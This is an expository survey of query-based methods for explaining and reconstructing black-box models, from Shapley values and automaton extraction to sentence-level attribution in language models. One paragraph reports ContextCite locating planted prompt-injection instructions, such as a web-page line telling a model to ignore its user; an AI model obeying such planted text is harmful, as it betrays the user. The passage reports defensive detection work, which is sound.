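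Seeing inside the model can make Shapley values easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which cases have algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees that predict a number, such algorithms exist for marginal averages, even with many kinds of correlation between inputs. Conditional averages for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the input distribution is a finite dataset, so a fast algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. This is a practical argument for marginal averages, separate from Janzing's.

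The problem is hard for neural networks, and for forests of trees that classify by majority vote, even in the simplest version, which fills in missing inputs from a single reference case. When the calculation involves an average, there is reason to expect hardness, because the shares add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], so computing them exactly would also give the model's exact average output. If the model encodes a logical formula, that average gives the number of ways to satisfy the formula, and nobody knows a fast way to count them. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that this link between attributions and averages extends to other indices from game theory, although for some the attribution may be easier to compute than the average.

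### Corrected Shapley values

Even an exact Shapley value can be zero for the only input that matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. When both inputs are 1, x₁ alone guarantees the output, and changing x₂ has no effect. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 3/4, which becomes 1 if we learn x₁ and 5/4 if we learn x₂. Revealing x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, while revealing it second lowers it by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant x₂ gets 1/4. Because the inputs are independent, marginal and conditional averages give the same Shapley values.

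In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concluded from examples like this that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed as explanations. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes a narrower view, blaming the function v and keeping Shapley's rule. The replacement is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call the resulting shares corrected SHAP scores. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. Its corrected score is zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example above, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the lender's applicant with no steady income and a clean record, income gets 1 and the record gets 0, which removes the puzzling +0.5.

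But corrected scores lose a lot of information. For the applicant with 6 points, income and record get 1/2 each, although losing the income takes away 6 points and losing the record takes away 4. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the output. They also count a tiny change in the output the same as a huge one, unless the user sets a tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues call ordinary SHAP scores misleading when they disagree with relevance. That warning is fair for anyone who reads a zero as "this input didn't matter", but it doesn't show that SHAP scores fail to divide up the distance from the average.

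*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that trees computing the same function have the same corrected scores. Marginal Shapley values already have this desirable property, because they depend only on f and the input distribution.

Computing corrected scores is also difficult. For some kinds of model, an algorithm with access to the model's internals can quickly check whether fixing a set of inputs guarantees the output. Someone who can only query the model would have to test every possible combination of the remaining inputs. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample when the model is complex. A set of inputs can pass this check even if the guarantee fails outside the sample.

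They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data, which has four inputs, to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' rankings are essentially uncorrelated. That is too strong for the smallest datasets, but the rankings do differ substantially on the larger ones. The comparison doesn't establish which ranking is more useful, because they didn't test whether either one helped anybody predict the model's output or make a decision.

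*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) compares logic-based scores from Shapley's rule with scores from the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of the other inputs equal weight. On two datasets, the two rankings had an average overlap of 0.97, while the Shapley version's overlap with SHAP was 0.10 and 0.13. The top-ranked inputs therefore depended much more on the quantity being divided than on the rule for dividing it.

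## How much of the function can a limited number of queries recover?

Attributions and counterfactuals describe f around one applicant. An auditor may instead want the whole function, to know the output for any input without another query. Eight queries were enough for the lender's table. For larger models, the number of queries needed depends almost entirely on what the auditor can assume about f.

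### Without assumptions

If f can be any function of n yes/no inputs, recovering it takes all 2ⁿ queries, because knowing some of the outputs doesn't constrain the rest. With 20 inputs, that is 1,048,576 queries.

Accepting a few errors doesn't reduce the number of queries needed by much. If f is a random function with yes-or-no outputs, guesses about the unqueried inputs are right half the time. Getting 99% of the outputs right therefore requires querying 98% of the inputs.

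More generally, suppose the auditor's assumptions leave M possible functions, and each query has r possible answers. Then q queries can distinguish at most r^q functions, so the auditor needs at least log M / log r queries. With no assumptions and yes/no outputs, M is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and the bound is 2ⁿ again. A good assumption lowers the bound by making M much smaller.

### Linear functions

A linear function of d inputs has the form f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, and d + 1 queries recover it exactly. The query with every input at 0 returns b, and the query with input i at 1 and the rest at 0 returns b + wᵢ.

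But these queries can't show whether the function is linear. The lender's model returns 0 for the empty form, 2 for a steady income alone, and 0 for either a clean record alone or the postcode flag alone. The auditor would conclude that f = 2·x₁ and predict a score of 2 for an applicant with both a steady income and a clean record, whose actual score is 6. One more query, on that applicant, would reveal the error.

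If only k of the d weights are nonzero, far fewer than d queries are enough, even when the auditor doesn't know which k. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed the theory behind this, called compressed sensing, in the mid-2000s. After one query to find b, the auditor submits inputs with random values throughout, so that each output gives a little information about every weight. Many sets of weights fit the outputs. The auditor chooses the set with the smallest Σ|wᵢ|, which tends to make most weights exactly zero.

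If k of the d weights are nonzero and the inputs are normally distributed, slightly more than 2k·ln(d/k) queries recover the correct weights with high probability. For five nonzero weights among 1,000, this means about 60 queries instead of 1,001. If the other 995 weights are small but not zero, the error in the recovered weights is at most proportional to the total size of those 995.

### Functions of a few inputs

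A function can also depend on only a few inputs without being linear. Suppose the lender's form has 1,000 yes/no fields, but the score still uses only income, now in field 137, and repayment record, in field 802. A form with "no" everywhere scores 0, and a form with "yes" everywhere scores 6. Binary search then finds a field that matters:

1. Answer "yes" in the first 500 fields only. The score is 2, which differs from 0, so at least one of these fields matters.
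2. Answer "yes" in the first 250 only. The score is still 2, so one of these matters.
3. Answer "yes" in the first 125 only. The score is 0, so one of fields 126 to 250 matters.
4. Keep halving the range until one field is left.

This takes about 10 queries, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A form with "yes" only in field 137 scores 2 and the all-yes form scores 6, so a second search between these two forms finds the repayment record.

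Each search needs two forms with different outputs, and finding them can take most of the queries. Suppose f depends on k yes/no fields and the auditor has found some but not all of them. Among random pairs of forms that agree on the fields already found, at least one pair in 2ᵏ, on average, will give different outputs. For k = 5, the chance that 150 pairs include none with different outputs is less than 1%. For k = 20, it could take millions of pairs to find one, because f might return 1 only when all twenty fields are 1. The number of queries needed therefore depends heavily on how many fields are relevant and hardly at all on how many are irrelevant.

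### Sums of a few terms

A model may use all its inputs but combine only a few at a time. The lender's formula is an example of a Möbius expansion, which represents a function of yes/no inputs as a weighted sum of products:

f(x) = Σ_S a_S · Π_{i∈S} xᵢ

where S runs over all sets of inputs. Every function of n yes/no inputs has exactly one such expansion. It has 2ⁿ coefficients, but many of them may be zero. The lender's has only two nonzero coefficients out of eight.

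If no product contains more than two inputs, the auditor needs to query only the forms with at most two yeses. The coefficient of x₁·x₂ is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. For the lender this is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. With thirty inputs, the method takes 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 queries, compared with more than a billion for the full table.

The Fourier expansion uses products of signs instead, where sᵢ is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The lender's function becomes 2 + 2·s₁ + s₂ + s₁·s₂. Its terms are the functional ANOVA effects when the inputs are independent coin flips. A function can be simple in one expansion and complicated in the other. For example, the product of ten yes/no inputs has one Möbius term and 1,024 Fourier terms, and these counts are reversed for the product of ten signs.

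In 1991 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published a way to find every large Fourier coefficient without knowing in advance which products have one. They split the products into those that include the first input and those that don't. They estimate each group's sum of squared coefficients by making random pairs of queries that differ at most in the first input. They discard any group with a small sum, split the rest according to the second input, and so on.

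If f returns only +1 or −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 groups can have a sum of 0.01 or more. Finding every coefficient of size 0.1 or more among thirty inputs therefore takes at most 200 estimates at each of thirty stages, even though there are more than a billion products. The method relies on choosing which pairs to query, so a fixed collection of past cases would not be enough.

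### Learning an automaton

Text has no fixed length, so a model that reads text has infinitely many possible inputs. Recovery is still possible if the model behaves like a finite automaton. This is a machine with a limited number of states, and each letter it reads moves it from one state to another. It answers "yes" or "no" depending on the state it ends in.

Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm recovers a deterministic finite automaton with two kinds of query. A membership query is an ordinary query, which asks whether the model accepts a string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the reply is either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the model disagree.

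Take a model that reads strings of the letter a and accepts those whose length is a multiple of three.

1. L* queries the empty string (yes), a (no) and aa (no). The empty string and a must lead to different states, but nothing yet separates a from aa. The algorithm proposes an automaton with two states that accepts only the empty string.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample aaa, which the model accepts.
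3. This separates a from aa, because adding one more a gives "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. L* adds a column to its table for the effect of one more a, and queries aaaa to complete it.

| String so far | Output | Output after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No |
| a | No | No |
| aa | No | Yes |
| aaa | Yes | No |

The table has three different rows, so the new proposal has three states. The row for aaa matches the row for the empty string, so the third a returns the machine to its starting state. This automaton is correct, and finding it took four membership queries and one counterexample.

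L\* works because two strings lead to the same state of the smallest correct automaton exactly when no continuation gives them different outputs (the Myhill–Nerode theorem). *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives computer-checkable proofs of the algorithm's guarantees. If the model behaves like a finite automaton and every counterexample is genuine, L\* finishes and its result is never larger than the smallest correct automaton. For the result to be correct as well, the equivalence check must never approve a wrong automaton.

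A trained model can't supply that check. Suppose a model accepts only one secret string of 20 letters, each a or b. An automaton with 22 states can do this, but finding the string by membership queries could take 2²⁰ attempts. L* avoids the search only because someone else provides the counterexample. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) points out that tests can guarantee correctness if the automaton's size is known. However, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states that may still be missing.

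### Automata from neural networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav first applied L* to trained networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers answered membership queries from the network's outputs but used its hidden states for equivalence queries. They divided the hidden states into regions and treated each region as one state of a second automaton. When this automaton and the one L* had proposed disagreed on a string, they ran the network on that string. Either the string was a counterexample to L*'s automaton, or a region had mixed two different states and needed splitting.

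One network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses, with perfect accuracy on its roughly 44,600 training strings. Within 400 seconds, a method that used the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples produced an automaton that agreed with the network on 99.98% of those strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. When the researchers searched by random sampling instead, the automaton agreed on 87.12% and handled only two levels. The hidden-state method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, which sampling missed. Anyone with black-box access could confirm that error with a single query, so the hidden states only helped the researchers find it faster.

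The method works only if a small automaton describes the network well. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on its test set but accepted "25.net". When time ran out, L* had built an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random guessing.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no hidden state that they update symbol by symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) deals with this by first training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider that step unnecessary and use the transformer's last activations as the state. They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven simple languages. For six of these, they recovered the intended automaton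 in 17 of 18 runs.

But the transformer doesn't always compute the same function as the intended automaton. For one of the six languages, all strings that start with 1, the extracted machines matched the transformers' outputs at the end of 100-symbol strings only 65% of the time on average. For the seventh language, strings with an odd number of ones, the transformers failed on strings longer than those in training, and the extracted machines predicted their outputs no better than chance.

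An equivalence check can also work from outputs alone if we accept a statistical guarantee. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, compare the model with the proposed automaton on random samples. For the i-th check they use

n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

samples. Over all the checks, the probability of approving an automaton that is wrong on more than a share ε of the input distribution is at most δ. With ε and δ both at 5%, the first check takes 74 samples. The guarantee doesn't cover a secret string that the distribution almost never produces.

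Da Silva and Yovine also found that an earlier method for languages with nested brackets can miss much of what a model accepts. The method assumed that the model rejects every badly formed string, so it never queried one. On a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, it recovered exactly the intended two-rule grammar. But when the researchers also queried badly formed strings, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. These queries were not a random sample, so the proportion doesn't estimate an error rate. The two-rule grammar agreed with the transformer on the well-formed strings they tested, but it was a very poor description of everything the transformer accepts.

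### Bends in a ReLU network

The outputs of some networks determine even their weights. Each unit in a ReLU network computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. The graph of the network's function therefore consists of flat pieces and bends only where some unit switches between zero and a positive value.

The one-input network f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, 2x − 6) has slope 0 up to x = 1, slope 1 from there to x = 3, and slope −3 after that. Each of its two units produces one bend, and the change of slope at the bend measures that unit's effect. But replacing the second term with −4·max(0, x − 3) gives exactly the same function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number never changes the function, and neither does reordering the units within a layer. No set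 of queries can distinguish networks that differ only in these ways.

When a network has many inputs, each first-layer unit turns on or off along a flat surface, whose position determines the unit's incoming weights and constant up to a common factor. A second-layer unit also switches along a surface, but this surface bends where it crosses a first-layer unit's surface, because one of the second-layer unit's inputs turns on or off there. So when two surfaces cross and only one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. The angle of the bend depends on the weight between the two units.

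Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that these surfaces determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and all the hidden weights, up to scaling and reordering. The proof requires the function's slope to change at every surface, and the surfaces of any two connected units to cross. Even then there are exceptions, though they have probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. If one unit is always off when the next is on, a small change to the weight between them changes no output, so queries can't recover that weight. In experiments on small networks, the researchers recovered first-layer weights very accurately but sometimes missed a few in the second layer.

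*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the theory to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of weight settings that the function determines up to scaling and reordering. Because the set is open, all sufficiently close settings also have this property. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't show that most weight settings have the property or that training tends to produce ones that do. The paper also constructs networks that have no removable units but whose weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than scaling, without changing the function.

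Even if the function determines the weights, computing them may be infeasible. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates any network with one hidden layer on normally distributed inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives one that exactly recovers networks with one hidden layer and many networks with two, in both cases under mild conditions that exclude special arrangements of the weights.

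Such a guarantee is unlikely to hold for all deeper networks. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that, above some fixed depth, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network of moderate size, even approximately and even if it can choose its queries freely. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard problems in cryptography is hard. It uses networks that compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

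The difficulty there is computation, since a few hundred queries may provide enough information to identify the function. If a secret 128-bit key determines the function and every output is one bit, about 256 random queries will almost certainly rule out every key but the right one. Finding that key could still require trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. Trained networks may be much easier to recover than these specially constructed ones, but the theorem rules out a method that works for every deep network.

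### Approximating the whole function

A complete copy of a large network is no easier to understand than the original, so many people use a global surrogate, which imitates f over the whole input distribution, unlike LIME's local surrogates. They query the model on many inputs and fit a decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear model to the outputs. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that each type has weaknesses. Whoever fits a linear model has to choose its input variables and may leave out one that matters only in combination with others. Small changes in the data can alter a whole tree.

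Fidelity is how closely the surrogate M reproduces the model's outputs. For labels, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For scores it is

R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − M(X))²] / Var(f(X))

With independent coin flips as inputs, the best linear surrogate for the lender's score is −1 + 4·x₁ + 2·x₂.

| Steady income | Clean record | Score | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −1 |
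| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 5 |

Every prediction is wrong by 1 point and the variance of the score is 6, so R² is 5/6, or about 83%. If the lender approves scores of 4 or more, the surrogate gets every decision right, so its agreement is 100%. But the surrogate adds 2 points for a clean record for everyone. This is the same average that partial dependence gives, and no applicant gains exactly 2 points from a clean record. A tree that splits first on income and then on the record would reproduce the scores exactly.

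High agreement can also mean very little. If a model rejects 95% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. Fidelity depends on the input distribution too, as the two-rule grammar for brackets shows.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations from surrogate models must be wrong. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate misdescribes the model wherever the two differ. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and a person relying on one can't tell whether it is correct. Rudin concludes that important decisions should use models that people can understand directly.

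Rudin also objects, correctly, that a surrogate can match the outputs while using different inputs, as the postcode model g does for f. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Changing only the recorded race would test ProPublica's claim directly, but that requires being able to query COMPAS on invented cases.

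Some uses can tolerate a known error, so the objection about the missing tenth is too strong as a general rule. If a surrogate and a model disagree on 2% of applicants, the surrogate's overall approval rate is within 2 percentage points of the model's. But all the disagreements could fall within a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and the surrogate's approval rate for that group could then be off by 20 points. So the surrogate may be good enough to estimate total lending but not to check for discrimination. For a single applicant, one query shows whether the two outputs match, but they can match for different reasons.

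Páez defends surrogates on other grounds, comparing them to toy models in science, such as Boyle's law for gases. On this view, a surrogate can give users a basic understanding of a system and help them decide how far to trust it without performing as well as the original. This is a reasonable aim, but users need to know roughly when a surrogate fails, as physicists do for Boyle's law, and an average fidelity score doesn't provide that information. Reporting the largest errors found and the kinds of input on which they occurred would help more. Even then, ruling out larger errors on untested inputs requires some assumption about f, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

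## Do these methods work on large language models?

The lender's model returns one number for each application. A large language model's input-output map f instead assigns each prompt a probability distribution over every possible answer. If an answer R consists of the tokens r₁ to r_m, its probability is

P(R | prompt) = P(r₁ | prompt) · P(r₂ | prompt, r₁) · … · P(r_m | prompt, r₁, …, r_{m−1})

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can write out the distribution over answers for even one prompt. Most researchers instead take one prompt and one answer, change parts of the prompt, and measure how the output changes.

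### What to measure and what to change

Suppose a language model reads a lender's notes about an applicant and recommends declining the loan. To find out which notes led to this, we could delete a note and see how much the probability of the recommendation falls. If the model's owner lets users look up the probability of any answer they choose, one query gives this probability exactly. Otherwise we would have to estimate it from samples, which is impractical for most answers. If an answer has 50 tokens and each has probability 0.9, the model would produce that exact answer only about once in 200 samples.

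The probability of one exact text can also change for unimportant reasons. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which give the same advice but generally have different probabilities. We could instead sample many answers before and after the change and compare the two sets by meaning. This can detect any change in meaning, but it takes many more queries, and the result depends on how we measure similarity.

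These methods are also harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the probability of an answer given the prompt is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. If we delete a note from the prompt but keep the original reasoning, the reasoning may still mention the note, and the answer's probability may barely change.

We also have to choose which parts of the prompt to change. Changing whole documents or sentences takes fewer queries than changing individual words, but gives less detail. Deleting words often leaves ungrammatical text that few users would submit. Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the prompt natural, but tests whether the answer depends on that particular word rather than on its meaning. An answer might depend entirely on the meaning of "accused" and still stay the same when "charged" replaces it.

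### Deleting sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of a context that caused a model to produce a statement. These can differ from the parts that support it. If a model misreads a note and makes a false statement, the note caused the statement but doesn't support it. ContextCite applies LIME's idea of a local linear surrogate:

1. Split the context into sentences.
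2. Make n copies of the context, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2.
3. For each copy, query the model for the probability p of the original statement, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a lasso that predicts this number from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution.

The conversion in step 3 is useful because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. The lasso helps because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 queries were enough to find the two that mattered. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure to attribute answers to individual tokens.

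The obvious alternative is leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time. It needs one query per sentence, and it can miss information that appears twice. Suppose two notes in the lender's file mention the same missed payment. The model recommends declining with probability 0.9 if the file contains at least one of the notes, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Deleting either note alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. On ContextCite's scale, the two probabilities are 2.2 and −2.2, and random deletion gives each note a weight of about 2.2.

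This is a better way to tell which notes matter. But the weights describe files with about half the notes missing, and we can't use them to predict what happens when we delete one note from the full file. As with partial dependence, the result depends on the distribution of inputs we average over.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions about documents and one of news articles to summarise. The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They compared it with leave-one-out and with three other ways to score a sentence:

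- the attention that the model's internal layers give to it
- the size of the gradient with respect to its embeddings
- its similarity in meaning to the statement

One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. Another checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Leave-one-out needs about five times as many queries in the dataset with the longest contexts, where they average 166 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation, for example by running the deletions on a smaller model, but smaller models give less faithful attributions.

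ContextCite also did well at finding planted instructions, such as an instruction in a web page to ignore the user. It ranked the planted sentence first in more than 95% of cases, though two of the four test sets contained only about twenty cases each. In one exception, Phi refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Phi refused even without the planted text, so this attribution was probably correct.

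### Words that work together

As with the lender's score, a linear surrogate leaves out interactions, which are common in language. Suppose a model scores how positive a film review is, and we delete the words "not" and "bad" from "This film is not bad":

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| Both | 1 |

If we keep each word with probability 1/2, the best linear surrogate gives "not" a weight of 1.5 and "bad" a weight of −0.5. Yet deleting "bad" from the full review lowers the sentiment score from 1 to 0, even though its weight is negative. The interaction between the two words, which the linear surrogate omits, accounts for 47% of the variance.

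Checking every combination of words is impractical for real texts, because 100 words form about 79 million sets of at most five. SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for the large coefficients of the Fourier expansion without testing every set. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five among 100 inputs.

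ProxySPEX adds the assumption that interactions are hierarchical. If three words have an important joint effect, then pairs of them probably do too. It works as follows:

1. Replace random sets of words with a mask token and query the model on each altered text.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are a sum of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
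3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which needs no further queries, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
4. Optionally, refit those coefficients to the model's outputs.

Trees suit this assumption because they add one input at a time. A tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad" can represent both the effect of "not" alone and the effect of the pair.

Butler and colleagues measured the hierarchy by removing one input from each of the largest interactions. On average, the smaller set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. They then compared ProxySPEX with a lasso on four tasks, using between 2·n·log₂(n) and 8·n·log₂(n) queries for n inputs, or 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a 256-word review. ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs on new masks about 15% to 25% more faithfully than the lasso on average, and it kept improving with more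 queries after the lasso had stopped improving. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

Only two of the four tasks used generative language models, both of them 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The evidence for hierarchy and for the tenfold saving comes from the other two, which used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Hierarchy is therefore a reasonable working assumption for larger models, but these results are not strong evidence for it. In practice, a few dozen queries with ContextCite will often identify the important sentences, and thousands more may be worthwhile when the wording of a particular sentence matters.

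### Telling an effect from chance

ContextCite needs the probability of a chosen statement. Rauba and colleagues assume that the user can only sample answers, so two answers may differ by chance even if the prompt stays the same. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, tests one word at a time:

1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace the word with a close synonym, which another language model supplies, and sample a second set.
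3. Convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the energy distance between the two sets.
4. Pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the distance. Repeat this 500 times.

The share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original one is the p-value. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. If Y and Y′ are answers to the original and altered prompts and d is the distance between two embeddings, the energy distance is

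2·E[d(Y, Y′)] − E[d(Y₁, Y₂)] − E[d(Y′₁, Y′₂)]

where Y₁ and Y₂ are two independent answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the variation within each set from the variation between them. For example, suppose every answer is either a refusal or a particular piece of advice, and d is 0 for two answers of the same kind and 1 otherwise. If the share of refusals goes from p to q, the energy distance is 2(p − q)². It is zero when the shares are equal, even though individual answers still vary.

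This is a sound way to separate an effect from noise, but it takes many queries. With 40 answers per prompt and three synonyms per word, a prompt of 100 different words needs about 12,000 queries. Even 40 answers per prompt can miss a moderate effect. If changing a word raises the refusal rate from 10% to 15%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 350 answers to each prompt.

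In one example, Rauba and colleagues applied the method to a patient's medical notes. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Their conclusion that the model was stable is too strong, because the test could easily have missed a small effect. The method also averages the p-values from different synonyms, which can hide a clear effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33.

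They also ranked the words of the medical prompt by importance for seven language models. The correlations between the models' rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They take this as evidence that the models respond to different words. But some of the disagreement may be noise, since the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when the samples were small. Repeating the analysis on a single model would show how much the rankings vary by chance.

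### Learning attributions from many answers

All these methods need new queries for every explanation. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of the work in advance. They collect prompts and answers from a language model and train a surrogate to give each pair a number, called its energy, that is low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. They then train a second network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences that led to a given sentence in the answer. Its training favours selections that have low energy when paired with that sentence while the rest of the prompt has high energy, and it penalises long selections.

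Training the interpreter takes 20,000 queries, after which it needs none to explain a prompt. The paper's version of LIME takes up to 1,000 queries per prompt. At that maximum, the interpreter uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

To test the selections, they asked language models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts and measured how strongly the new biography implied the original sentence. They then gave it only the remaining facts, measured again, and subtracted the second result from the first. A higher number is better:

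| How the facts were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using sampled text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words in the fact and the sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The interpreter did nearly as well as LIME without making any queries when it produced an explanation, which is an advantage when auditing thousands of similar prompts. But the measure favours longer selections. A random half of the facts would score about zero on average, while a small random selection scores below zero because the remaining facts contain more information.

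The interpreter did much worse on other measures. When Rezaee and colleagues used the original sentence's log-likelihood, scaled from 0 to 1, the interpreter scored 0.124 for Llama and simple word matching scored 0.725. They attribute the gap to the fact that word matching tends to pick facts that share exact phrases with the sentence. That is a reasonable objection to any measure that depends on exact wording, but the log-likelihood comes directly from the language model, so such a large gap is hard to dismiss.

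The interpreter also learns mainly from which sentences occur together, rather than from changing a prompt and observing the result, so Rezaee and colleagues describe its attributions as observational. For an answer about why people say "half a dozen", the interpreter gave a weight of 0.82 to the request "Explain like I'm five" and 0.18 to the question itself. GPT-4o mini gave the question 0.70 and the request no weight. Deleting the request and sampling new answers would show which set of weights fits the model better.

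### A pattern across prompts

Attributions describe one answer at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a regularity that holds across thousands of prompts and needs only the model's outputs. They attach each of many continuations f to each of many prompts h and record how likely every token z is to come next:

L(z | h, f) = log P(z | h, f) − (average of log P over all tokens)

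Anyone who can see all the next-token probabilities can calculate these centred logits. The logits form a large matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a token.

A matrix has rank d if d of its rows are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. If the row for prompt C were half the row for prompt A plus twice the row for prompt B, we could predict the model's next token after C followed by any listed continuation by querying only A and B.

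Golowich and colleagues built such matrices for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. They kept only 50 likely tokens for each continuation so that the matrices were small enough to store. The matrices were close to ones of much lower rank. A language model's last layer produces all its next-token logits from a few thousand numbers, but this limits the rank only when the continuation is empty. An untrained OLMo-1b model didn't show the low-rank pattern, which appeared early in training.

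The singular values of a matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how close it is to low rank. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the first r. For most of the trained models, σᵢ was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2. The sum of i^(−2α) stays finite only if α is greater than 1/2. In that case a fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the matrix becomes, whereas for α below 1/2 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

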